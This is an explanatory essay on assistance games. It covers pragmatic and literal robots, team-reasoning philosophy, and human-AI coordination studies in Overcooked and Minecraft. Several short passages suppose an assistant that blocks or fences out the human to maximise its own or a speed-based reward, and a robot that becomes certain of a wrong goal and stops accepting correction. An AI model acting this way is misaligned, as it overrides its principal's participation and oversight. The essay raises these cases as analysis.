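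This happens whenever b is below 1/3, where 2b/(1 + b) equals one half. The formula already assumes that the human never makes a mistake, so expecting even greater rationality would not help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related effect in their navigation experiment, where the teaching human did best when the robot expected moderately rational behaviour. When the robot expected near-perfect behaviour, it would predict the same route for many values of θ, and the human had no way to show which value was correct.

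### From a lone human to a pragmatic robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem with a hierarchy of four models, each named for its player and level. The figures below are for b = 0.2.

1. **H0** is a human who acts as if alone. They place a block at the side if they want the wide shape, and choose at random if they want the tall one.
2. **R1** is a literal robot that expects H0. It usually gives its best reply but sometimes makes mistakes, and the mistakes are rarer when they would cost more. With its noise set so that the odds between two actions are exp(difference in expected value), it places the last block at the side 34% of the time after seeing a block at the side. After seeing a block on top, it places another on top 12% of the time.
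3. **H2** is a pedagogic human who expects R1 and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.
4. **R3** is a pragmatic robot that expects H2, updates its belief accordingly and gives its best reply.

The paperclips and staples example went through the first three of these steps. In the block example, H2 compares these expected rewards:

| What H2 wants | Placing at the side | Placing on top |
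|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If H2 wants the tall shape, placing a block on top is better because it leaves R1 in no doubt, so R1 makes fewer mistakes. If H2 wants the wide shape, R1 can produce it only by mistake, and placing a block at the side makes that mistake possible. H2 therefore chooses a different action for each shape, although H0 could have placed the block at the side for either.

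R3 can now identify the shape from a single action. A block at the side means wide and a block on top means tall, whatever R3 believed before, unless it gave one of the shapes a probability of zero. R3 places its own block at the side in both cases, which completes whichever shape the human started. A robot that always placed its block at the side, without interpreting the human's action, would do equally well in this step.

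### When one step is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that H2 and R3 form an optimal pair if three conditions hold.

The human has to be almost perfectly rational. Suppose that H2 also makes mistakes, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward). After R3 sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is 31% if β is 1, 53% if β is 3, and 95% if β is 10, and reaches 100% only in the limit as β goes to infinity.

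Each of H2's actions must also be best for at most one goal. With three possible shapes and only two places to put a block, two of the shapes would have to share a signal. The researchers leave such cases for future work.

Finally, the human must be able to use the signals and still reach the reward that the pair could earn if the robot already knew θ. The paperclips and staples example does not meet this condition, because teaching the robot there means giving up some reward.

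If all three conditions hold, the pair gets as much reward as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start, which is the most any policy pair can get. As in any team problem, each policy in the best pair is a best reply to the other. The method is fast because it only has to check each combination of goal, human action and robot action. With ten goals, three human actions and five robot actions, there are 150 combinations.

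The proof relies on R1 making occasional mistakes. If R1 always gave its best reply, it would complete the tall shape whatever the human did. Both actions would then be worth 0 to a human who wanted the wide shape and 2 to one who wanted the tall shape, so H2 would have no reason to send different signals. The mistakes can be as rare as we like, but the rarer they are, the smaller the differences in value between the two actions that H2 has to notice. If R1 were ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, β would have to be about 1,700 instead of 10 for R3's belief to reach 95%.

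### In what sense the pragmatic robot is corrigible

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible in the short term and the pragmatic robot corrigible from any starting belief, meaning that the human always has an action that will get it to pursue the right goal. This is an advantage, since a human who wants the wide shape has no such action with the literal robot when b is below 1/3.

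The pragmatic robot responds to the human's action because it treats the action as evidence about θ. This is weaker than corrigibility in the usual sense, which requires the robot to accept correction, including shutdown, without resisting. If the human places a block in the wrong position by accident, the robot takes this as evidence for the wrong shape. If it expects no mistakes at all, it becomes certain, and no later evidence can change its belief. The result also depends on the true goal being among those the robot considers possible.

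### Whether the explanation needs a "we"

At each level of the ladder, one player replies to a model of the other, and neither compares joint plans, which favours the individual reading. In Hi-Lo, best-reply reasoning is circular because it has no starting point, but here it can start from what the human would do alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this starting point to a *focal point*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people converge on because it stands out, such as noon as a time to meet.

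The researchers evaluate the result as a "team strategy", but this doesn't require a group that reasons or acts, because the value of a pair of policies equals each player's expected payoff before anyone learns θ. Interpreting the players as a team requires the stronger claim that they choose their actions by comparing pairs of policies.

Comparing pairs has an advantage in the block example. When b is 0.2, H0 and an R1 that never makes mistakes build the tall shape every time, which is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average. The best pair of policies is worth 2, but H0 and this R1 are best replies to each other, so neither player can improve on 1.6 alone, as in the drinks game. R1's mistakes let best-reply reasoners move away from this pair, while team reasoners would choose the best pair directly, because it is the only one worth 2. So the ladder replaces the "we" with two other assumptions,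 that both players start from the lone human and that the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes.

Neither approach is enough when several conventions are equally good. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, the human presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, and either button could stand for either colour. The ladder doesn't help. Pressing a button achieves nothing for a human acting alone, so H0 presses one at random, R1 learns nothing from the press, and H2 has no reason to prefer either button. A team reasoner faces the same tie as in the drinks game. People would presumably match the colours, but neither approach explains why.

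Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, distinguish two kinds of explanation for such choices. In the first, players see that they would do better by following a rule that singles out one convention, such as "match the colours", than by guessing, which turns the problem into a Hi-Lo game. In the second, the most naive players simply favour whatever stands out, and more sophisticated players respond to them. Faillo and colleagues warn that the second kind becomes trivial if the naive players are allowed to reason as a team. The ladder avoids this problem because H0 ignores the robot.

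The ladder could still rely on a joint plan when it values future steps. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that, after the current step, the two players act like a single "hive mind" that knows θ. The assumption makes no difference in the block example, which has no later steps. In longer games of their kind, the robot sees each human action before replying. Once both know θ, individuals can find the best plan by working backwards, because the last player to move can choose the best action, the player before can foresee this, and so on. The assumption matters more if the players move at the same time. With the two coffee machines, a hive mind would count on a payoff of 4 from the kitchen machine. Individual players can't be sure of meeting there through best-reply reasoning, but they could be if they reasoned as a "we".

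Some models assume a shared "we" from the start and need fewer levels of reasoning. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, a signaller knows which item in a grid is the target and can name only one feature of it, such as "red". The signaller and the receiver both interpret signals from the point of view of an imagined "we". In simulations with six items, the shallowest version of this model earned 78% of the best possible reward in one layout, while the deepest version of a standard model, in which signaller and receiver reason about each other, earned 50%. But when working out what a signal meant, the standard model's receiver ignored how far each player would have to walk. An individual who wanted to maximise the shared reward would take this into account too, so the comparison doesn't show that the advantage came from the "we".

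In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), the "we" appears only in the robot's model of the human. The robot assumes that the human makes a plan for both of them, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions part of the plan, as in "Can you pass me the red key?" It infers the goal from the human's words and actions, then chooses the actions that minimise the expected cost of reaching it. If the human asks for one red key but seems to be heading for a gem behind two red doors, the robot fetches two.

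In 30 puzzles with locked doors, this robot gave the true goal an average probability of 74%, compared with 67% for 100 human participants. Robots that followed the instruction literally took about one and a half times as many steps to reach the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't test a robot that used a ladder of best replies, so the results don't show which approach is better.

The robot's own actions do not come from the human's plan, so it learns only from what the human does and says. If it treated its own past inaction as part of that plan, it might conclude that the human had chosen a goal that required no help. The robot can attribute a joint plan to the human while making its own choices as an individual.

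Which model of the human is more accurate may depend on the game. Faillo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Bardsley and colleagues in which two players tried to choose the same option out of five. Matching on any of the first four paid 10, and matching on the fifth paid 9. If nothing distinguishes the first four, players who each pick one of them at random will match only a quarter of the time and earn 2.5 on average. A player who reasons as a team member therefore chooses the fifth option, while a player who assumes that the other chooses at random picks one of the first four. In Amsterdam large majorities chose the fifth, but in Nottingham players chose all five about equally often. Faillo and colleagues' own experiments confirmed that people are less likely to reason as a team when the team's best option looks worse than each of the others taken separately. In an assistance game,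 a person might likewise overlook a signal that slightly reduces the reward but that the robot could not mistake for any other.

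## When the robot does not know how the human reasons

The same person may reason as a team member in one situation and as an individual in another, so a robot can know exactly what the human wants and still not know how the human will choose. This uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about θ, but the same behaviour is evidence about both.

Take the two coffee machines again, where the human and the robot have to choose the same one. Suppose the human prefers the coffee from one machine, and the robot thinks each machine is equally likely to be the favourite. Whichever it is, there is a 60% chance that the human reasons as a team member and goes to the favourite. Otherwise the human goes to the hall machine out of habit. If the robot sees the human go to the hall, Bayes' rule gives

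P(prefers hall | goes to hall) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 5/7 ≈ 71%.

A robot that was certain the human used team reasoning would put this at 100%, and one that was certain the human acted from habit would leave it at 50%. If the human reasons the same way every day, watching for longer doesn't help, because people who prefer the hall machine and people who go there out of habit behave identically. The robot would need other evidence, such as the human's answer to a question.

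### A plan that allows for failure

Bacharach's *circumspect team reasoning* requires only a probability w that a player identifies with the pair, rather than common knowledge that both do. In Gold and Sugden's account, the team chooses a *protocol*, which lists an action for each member. Only the members who turn out to be team reasoning will follow it, so the best protocol is the one with the highest expected payoff given how the others are likely to act.

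Suppose both players know that the human prefers the kitchen machine, so θ is no longer in doubt. Choosing the kitchen is Hi and choosing the hall is Lo, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 as before. The robot always follows the plan. The human follows it with probability w and otherwise plays Lo out of habit.

| Plan | Payoff if the human follows it | Payoff if the human plays Lo out of habit | Expected payoff | When w = 0.6 |
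|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose Hi** | 4 | 0 | 4w | 2.4 |
| **Both choose Lo** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Human Hi, robot Lo** | 0 | 3 | 3(1 − w) | 1.2 |
| **Human Lo, robot Hi** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team should plan on Hi only if 4w is more than 3, which means w is more than 3/4. Lo is the safe plan because it works with both kinds of human.

A best-reply robot that expects a team-reasoning human to choose Hi treats that choice as fixed and compares only its own two actions, the first and third rows of the table. Hi is better whenever 4w is more than 3(1 − w), that is, when w is more than 3/7. At w = 0.6 this robot chooses Hi and expects a payoff of 2.4, although the pair could have had 3 for certain.

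Neither player can do better by switching alone. If the robot switched to Lo while team-reasoning humans kept choosing Hi, the expected payoff would fall to 1.2. Both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, since a robot that expects Lo from everyone should choose Lo. On the individual reading, the robot ends up in whichever equilibrium it expects, whereas on the team reading it compares the two plans and selects Lo, because it can change the human's part of the plan as well as its own.

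The threshold is higher if the robot may also fail to team reason. If each player independently follows the plan with probability w and otherwise plays Lo, the Hi plan has an expected value of 4w² + 3(1 − w)², which is more than 3 only when w exceeds 6/7. Gold gives a formula for the corresponding threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When mutual cooperation is worth 8 to the team, mutual defection 6 and a mismatch 5, the team should plan to cooperate if w is above 1/2. With these payoffs, an individual who had adopted the team's goal would cooperate if the other player's probability of cooperating was above 1/4.

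These results depend on what people do when they are not team reasoning. If they chose a machine at random instead of going to the hall, the expected payoff would be 2 + 2w for the Hi plan and 1.5 + 1.5w for the Lo plan, so Hi would be better for any w. Nearly all the students in Bardsley's experiment chose the better match, so the example needs something like a strong habit to make Lo likely.

The human also has to know w. Gold and Sugden compare this kind of knowledge to an underground organisation's oath, which every member knows and expects any other member to know. Bacharach thought that people who come to see a problem as one "for us" also get a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. A robot would have to estimate w from data, and the human's estimate might be different. If a team-reasoning human assumes that both players are on the team, and so chooses Hi, a robot that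 follows the Lo plan at w = 0.6 earns 1.2 instead of 2.4.

Communication can help the pair more than a better estimate of how the human reasons. If team-reasoning humans say "kitchen" before setting off, the robot can match both kinds of human, and the pair earns 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 on average. The robot could also speak first by asking "Shall we use the kitchen machine?", which might lead the human to think in terms of "we". Gold and Sugden quote a note by Bacharach in which "Would you like to dance?" has this effect.

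When the robot knows that the human will not team reason, w is 0 and the robot is the only member following the plan. It then does what is best for the pair given the human's behaviour, which is what a best-reply robot does. On Sugden's account, a robot in this position would not team reason and would need another way to choose.

### Mistaking a literal human for a teacher

A robot may also be unsure whether the human is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse, interpreting a teacher literally or interpreting a literal human as a teacher. They prove that in any common-payoff game the second is at least as bad as the first. The proof takes three steps:

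1. The pragmatic robot gives its best reply to the pedagogic human, so with that human it does at least as well as the literal robot.
2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human. This is an assumption about what teaching achieves, and the teacher doesn't have to be perfect.
3. The literal robot gives its best reply to the literal human, so with that human it does at least as well as the pragmatic robot.

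The four pairs therefore rank, from best to worst, with ties possible: pedagogic human with pragmatic robot, pedagogic human with literal robot, literal human with literal robot, and literal human with pragmatic robot.

The block-building example shows how this works. When the prior probability of the wide shape is 0.2 and the robot makes no mistakes in giving its best reply, the average rewards are:

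| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic human** | 1.6 | 2 |
| **Literal human** | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot does badly with the literal human because a literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the robot then infers that they want the wide one.

The ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, but not that it is better on average. That depends on how common teachers are and how much reward each mistake loses. If w is now the probability that the human is teaching, the pragmatic robot in this example earns 1.2 + 0.8w on average and the literal robot earns 1.6, so the pragmatic robot does better when w is above 1/2. A robot that knew w and allowed for both kinds of human would switch from the literal to the pragmatic interpretation at w = 1/2, and would always earn the larger of the two averages.

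Milli and Dragan then tested the two robots on the behaviour of 60 people, which Mark Ho and colleagues had recorded for an earlier study. Each person walked across a coloured grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own walk. The other group knew that a learner would watch their walk and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. People in the second group often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles.

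The robots had to identify the reward function from these walks. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot had done much better than the literal one with simulated teachers, so the real teachers must have differed from the model.

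Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching much. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Giving the robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour did not help either, even though this model predicted people's walks much better.

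A more accurate model of people can make the robot's inferences worse, as Milli and Dragan show with an example that is adapted here to drinks. Three people want coffee and six want tea. Two of the coffee drinkers reach for the coffee jar and one for a mug, while two of the tea drinkers reach for a mug and four for the teapot. In an accurate model, one third of each group reaches for a mug. If the robot uses this model and starts by thinking that coffee and tea are equally likely, it learns nothing when someone reaches for a mug. If the model wrongly has two thirds of tea drinkers reaching for a mug, the robot puts the chance of tea at 2/3, which happens to be correct.

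The example works because the robot's prior is also wrong, and that error offsets the one in its model of the human. With the correct prior, the accurate model would give 2/3 as well. No robot can do better on average than one with a perfect model and a correct prior, but a robot that has neither can get worse when its designers improve only one of them.

Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach. In 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that pragmatic robots respond more to what the human does, whether or not their model of the human is accurate, and so give the human more control. In the block example, if the pragmatic robot misreads a block at the side, a person who wants the tall shape can start on top next time. If people learn to do this, the average reward with the pragmatic robot rises from 1.2 to 2. With the literal robot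 it stays at 1.6, because people still can't get the wide shape.

This reply changes the standard from how well the robot does with people as they are to how well people could do with the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test this on people. Ho's recordings can't settle the question either, because people gave their demonstrations without seeing how these robots would interpret what they did.

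### Partners who are not copies

A robot can make a similar mistake by expecting the human to act as it would. In the 2010s researchers often trained game-playing systems by *self-play*, in which a system practises against copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that self-play works better in competition than in cooperation. In competition, a player who has prepared for the best possible opponent can only benefit when the opponent makes a mistake. But in one of the paper's common-payoff games, the AI chooses a branch because it expects the human to complete a plan worth 8. The human makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

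The experiments used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. Both cooks know the reward, so they are uncertain only about what their partner will do. Some agents learned by self-play or by playing with a population of other agents. Another trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. A planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did.

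The planner is close to Hakli's simulating robot. It did very well with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply with a simulated human, largely because it planned for a human who moves optimally. Agents trained by self-play showed the same drop. The agent trained with a model of people did much better with the simulated human. It also did better with real people in most kitchens, though by a smaller margin.

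These results count against a robot that plans as if w were 1, but not against circumspect team reasoning, which Carroll and colleagues did not test. Responding to a model of the human was not always safer. A planner that did this beat the joint planner when its model of its partner was exact, but it could do much worse when the model was approximate, because the two cooks got stuck.

### Learning a human model for Minecraft

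In Overcooked, the robot knows what counts as success. But in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, where only the human can see the plan of the house, the robot is uncertain about both its partner and θ. The players build on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. They earn 1 point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose 1 for each mistake.

A standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant no longer shares the human's payoff, and might stop the human from building so that it could do the building itself. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next action. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible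 sequences of moves.

The assistant also needed a simulated human to train with, so the researchers compared eight models of human behaviour. Two learned to build as efficiently as possible. Three imitated five people, using recordings of them building alone, building with a human assistant, or both. Three more combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL. The table shows the two efficient builders and the best model of each other kind. Lower prediction error means the model better predicted what people did next when building alone.

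| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with efficient builders did worst, which agrees with Carroll and colleagues' findings. Those trained with piKL models did best overall, although imitation alone predicted individual actions slightly better. With the piKL model in the table, the final assistant built about 26% of the house, and the number of blocks the human model placed or broke fell from 245 to 179.

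Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

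Half of the recordings showed people working with a helper, so the data already included any teaching they did. This assistant therefore did not need to be told whether people were literal or pedagogic, which avoids having to choose between Milli and Dragan's two models, but it can only learn about habits that the recordings contain.

### Training with many kinds of partner

Later work has tried to prepare robots for partners that no single model describes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained a population of agents by self-play in many kitchens. They kept copies from early, middle and late in training, so the population included clumsy and skilled cooks. They then trained a new agent to work with all these partners in many kitchens, and to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on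 what the partner does.

Seventy-three people played Overcooked with this agent and five other agents in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the rest, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the others had. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. Its internal state contained information about its partner's skill, so it had learned to estimate something about how the partner would act, much as a circumspect team reasoner needs to estimate w.

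Zhang and colleagues also qualify an earlier finding that agents trained through self-play, with copies of themselves, could work with people if they practised in enough different kitchens. In a simpler game, where two players had to meet at one of two places, agents trained this way still formed private conventions. With new partners and new meeting places, they earned about half as much reward as the agent that had trained with varied partners.

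Training with partners of more varied skill and habits still does not cover partners with different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although this takes more steps than onion soup. An agent that has trained only with efficient onion cooks spoils the tomato soup. By the agent's standard, the human is failing to do their part in the best plan, but the human has a different plan because they want something else.

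Training with varied partners also teaches a robot to respond to their existing behaviour, because their policies stay fixed while it learns. Suppose that 60% of its partners go to the kitchen machine and 40% to the hall. The robot will learn to go to the kitchen and earn 2.4. Its training will not lead it to the plan worth 3, which requires the partners to change too.

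## Whether a shared payoff makes the robot a team member

A robot that has learned to respond to its human partners shares their payoff, but it takes no part in deciding what they should do together. Whether it is on a team with them depends on what makes people a team, and philosophers have proposed stricter and looser tests for that. An assistance game meets part of each test by definition. The other parts either depend on the robot's algorithm or are not met.

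### Tuomela's conditions for the we-mode

Tuomela's *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* defends the strictest test. People in the we-mode act for a group reason, satisfy Tuomela's *collectivity condition*, and are collectively committed to what they are doing.

Under the collectivity condition, which Preyer and Peter paraphrase as "necessarily being in the same boat", the members can only succeed or fail together. A robot in an assistance game seems to satisfy this condition by construction, because every outcome gives it the same payoff as the human. But for Tuomela it matters why the members succeed together. When people build a bridge in the we-mode, the only goal is the group's, and each person has it as a member. If each person merely has a personal goal of building the bridge with the others, somebody can still define "the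 group's goal" so that they all achieve it at once. Tuomela regards that link as external, because the members did not form a goal for their group. The shared reward in CIRL is external in this sense, since the human already had it and the designers gave it to the robot.

A group reason is a fact about the group that gives its members a reason to do their parts. If a club has accepted the goal of painting its clubhouse, for example, a member can act for that reason without personally caring about the clubhouse. The robot's reason for an action is that the action will probably raise the human's reward, which is a fact about one person. Some algorithms come closer to acting for a group reason. Hakli's planning robot, for instance, places a brick because the group plan assigns it that brick. But the group has accepted the plan only if the human has, and the definition of CIRL doesn't require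 the human to accept a plan.

Collective commitment is missing altogether. Members of a we-mode group commit themselves together to a course of action and give the group some of their authority over what they do. Normally, a member who wants to withdraw needs the group's permission, and nobody can have this kind of commitment alone. A CIRL robot drops its part in a plan as soon as it expects a higher reward from doing something else, and needs nobody's permission. The human hasn't given up any authority either. Collective commitment doesn't follow from the payoffs, but designers could add it, which might also give the robot a reason to defer to the human.

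### Intentions that come from team reasoning

Gold and Sugden's test in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007) is easier for a robot to pass. They argue that whether an intention is collective depends on the reasoning that led to it, and illustrate this with two stories about Hi-Lo. In the first, each player chooses Hi because they think the other is equally likely to choose either action. In the second, both players choose Hi by team reasoning. The players behave identically in both stories, but only those in the second have collective intentions.

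On Gold and Sugden's account, whether the robot is a team member depends mainly on its algorithm. A robot that predicts the human's behaviour from recordings and chooses its best reply has an individual intention, even if its action happens to be its part in the best joint plan. If the robot instead compares pairs of human and robot policies and carries out its half of the best pair because that pair is best, it has at least its own side of a collective intention. It doesn't need to feel that it belongs to a team, because Gold and Sugden describe a type of reasoning and make no metaphysical claims about groups.

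The definition of CIRL supplies some premises of a team reasoner's argument. Both players know who is in the pair and that they have the same payoff. They also need to know which policy pair is best, which the hidden θ complicates. In one version of the drinks game, the human wants coffee 70% of the time and signalling right reduces the payoff by 0.1. Before the human sees θ, both players can work out that using left for coffee is the better convention on average. But a human who turns out to want tea would get 1 under the opposite convention and only 0.9 under this one. The players agree about which pair is best only if the human keeps ranking the pairs by their average value, despite now knowing more than the robot.

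The definition of an assistance game does not include the assumption that both players identify with the pair and know that they both do. Designers can program the robot to treat the pair as a single agent, but they can't make the human do the same, and a person who thinks of the robot as a tool does not identify with the pair.

The robot fits Sugden's own version of team reasoning less well. In that version, a member doesn't have to want to pursue the team's objective if the others don't, but a CIRL robot pursues the human's reward whether or not the human cooperates.

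### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Bratman's account uses only the intentions of individuals. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* says that two people share an intention to cook dinner together if each intends that they cook it, and intends that they do so by way of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. They must also know this about each other. Their plans fit together if some way of cooking the dinner would carry out both. If both people plan to use the only frying pan at six o'clock, one of the plans will have to change.

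Bratman also describes a fuller kind of cooperation, which Gold and Sugden discuss. In it, each person responds to what the other does, as singers do in a duet, and would help the other with a problem in at least some circumstances. He contrasts this with "pre-packaged cooperation", in which people settle their roles in advance and then carry them out without interacting.

A CIRL robot is built to maximise the shared reward, so it has a reason to help the human whenever helping raises that reward. How much the players respond to each other depends on the game. If the human and the robot each choose a coffee machine once, at the same moment, their cooperation is at best pre-packaged, because neither can respond to the other's choice. In a game with many steps, they see each other's actions, and a good policy will usually respond to them.

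Bratman also requires each participant to adopt the success of the other's intention as a goal. A shared payoff doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the reward in the Minecraft game depends only on how soon the house is finished. An assistant that could build faster by fencing the human out would do so, and the human's intention to build would contribute nothing. If the human's reward also depends on taking part, the assistant has a reason to leave them some of the work, as long as the values of θ it considers possible include some that reward taking part.

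The robot may not have intentions in Bratman's sense. For Bratman, an intention is part of a plan that a person keeps over time and uses to work out further steps. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* traces acting together to the same planning capacity that people use to organise their own activities. A CIRL robot can choose afresh at every step, using only the current state and its belief about θ. Hakli's robot, which commits to an outline and then fills it in, is closer to Bratman's model. But Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, so a robot that fails one might still share an intention with a human.

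Gold and Sugden think their account and Bratman's can work together. A shared intention of Bratman's kind commits people to cooperating before they have settled the details, which they can then settle by team reasoning. An algorithm that computes the best policy pair in an assistance game settles the details but doesn't commit the human and the robot to cooperating.

### The case for the individual reading

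A CIRL robot is most naturally described as working for somebody else. The reward function is the human's, and the robot has no interests of its own for the pair to consider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the players a "human or principal" and a "robot or agent", and they want the robot to know that it is trying to maximise the human's reward. This fits the pro-group I-mode, in which an individual adopts a goal and reasons alone about how to promote it.

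*Joint Actions We-Mode and I-Mode* argues that Tuomela's we-mode cannot be satisfactorily distinguished from the pro-group I-mode, and that we should therefore explain collective intentions in individual terms. If that is right, even two people painting a house have no special kind of membership that the robot lacks.

Tuomela's best reply is that the we-mode and the I-mode lead to different choices. A theorem of Bacharach's implies that when both players of Hi-Lo are certain to reason as a team, the only equilibrium is for both to choose Hi. If they reason as individuals who each want the best for the group, both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) take Bacharach's results as evidence that the we-mode does not reduce to the I-mode.

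Ludwig again objects that individuals can find the best combination too, if both intend to maximise the group's payoff and know this about each other. Tuomela answers that players who choose independently can't be sure of each other. Much of this dispute turns on what "maximise" means, as an assistance game shows. Let V be the value of a policy pair and π̂ᴴ the policy that the robot expects the human to follow. The robot could do either of these calculations:

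- choose πᴿ to maximise V(π̂ᴴ, πᴿ)
- choose the pair (πᴴ, πᴿ) that maximises V(πᴴ, πᴿ), then follow πᴿ

"Maximise the human's reward" describes both calculations. Ludwig's argument works if each player intends to bring about the best pair, as in the second calculation. In the first, the robot still has to find π̂ᴴ. The pro-group I-mode therefore describes a best-reply robot well, but it doesn't explain how a robot that uses the second calculation reaches its decision.

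But the second calculation is not enough to put a robot in the we-mode. Tuomela concedes that Bacharach's theorem takes no account of group reasons, collectivity or collective commitment. A robot can therefore reason as a team member would without being committed to the team.

### The case for the team reading

In CIRL, the value V is defined for pairs of policies, so a robot's policy has no value by itself. This is one argument for seeing the robot as a team member, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the human as an actor in a problem that "both actors collectively solve". But this dependence does not by itself make the players a team, because strategies depend on each other in every game. The value of a chess opening, for example, depends on how the opponent replies. CIRL differs from chess because each policy pair has the same value for both players. The question "What should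 we do?" therefore has an answer whenever one pair is best, though a player may still never consider it.

A better argument is that a team's goal can come from one of its members. A guide who runs beside a blind athlete may have no goal except the athlete's goal of winning, but they are still a team. Gold and Sugden's argument requires every member to want the team's payoff to be as large as possible, but it doesn't matter who wanted this first. So the robot's lack of interests of its own doesn't exclude it from the team.

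But unlike the robot, the guide agreed to run and would let the athlete down by stopping halfway for no good reason. Their shared goal is only part of why we call the guide and the athlete a team, and the rest is close to what Tuomela means by collective commitment.

### A servant on the team

The two readings can also be combined, with the robot as a servant within a team that includes the human. "Servant" here describes whose interests count, whereas the serving robot in the example of the two coffee machines was one that chose its best reply. Whose interests an agent serves is separate from how it decides what to do. A butler serving an employer can lay the table because that is the butler's part in the household's plan for dinner, or because the cook always has the food ready by seven.

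This view explains more than either reading alone, because it accepts that only the human's reward counts and lets the robot start from the best joint plan. Tuomela's theory also allows such groups, since in a hierarchical group an order can be the members' reason for doing their parts.

The robot's lower rank is hard to explain. If the human departs from the best joint plan, an equal partner could complain that the human isn't doing their part, but a servant couldn't, because the plan binds only the servant. But the payoffs don't distinguish between the players in this way. If a departure reduces the pair's reward by 1 unit, the loss is the same whoever departs. The human's authority over the plan therefore needs some basis other than the shared reward.

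The human may also not think of the pair as a team. Gold and Sugden describe the philosopher Donald Regan's principle for groups in which only some people cooperate. Each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results, given what the non-cooperators do. If the robot is the only one cooperating, this again means choosing its best reply to the human.

### When the description makes no difference

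A deflationary view is that the distinction between a team member and a maximiser doesn't matter if the robots behave in the same way. Suppose two companies sell robots that follow identical stored tables of responses. One company calculated its table as the robot's half of the best policy pair, and the other calculated the best reply to the human it expected. It seems pointless to ask which robot is the team member. Gold and Sugden's test doesn't help, because neither robot reasons, although the test could still apply to the designers.

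The deflationary view is right about these robots, but it applies to few others. A robot that computes its own policy may behave differently once the payoffs or the human's habits change, as the moved-brick example showed. Two robots therefore count as behaving the same only if they would also act alike in situations that haven't arisen yet. If they would act alike in all of those, they are hard to tell apart in any useful way.

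### When a pair counts as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a precise test of this kind. They count a group as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour, even when something changes, by treating its joint actions as one agent's rational pursuit of a goal. They worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has, but the test applies to any group.

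The test compares a detailed causal model, which contains each member's policy and the payoffs, with a simple one that replaces the members with one agent. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one if every change it covers, such as a new set of payoffs, leads to the same results in both.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to two agents who share the payoffs of a Hi-Lo game, so their analysis also holds for the coffee machines. The table shows what different pairs do when the better coffee moves from the kitchen to the hall. It leaves out random choices, as their example does.

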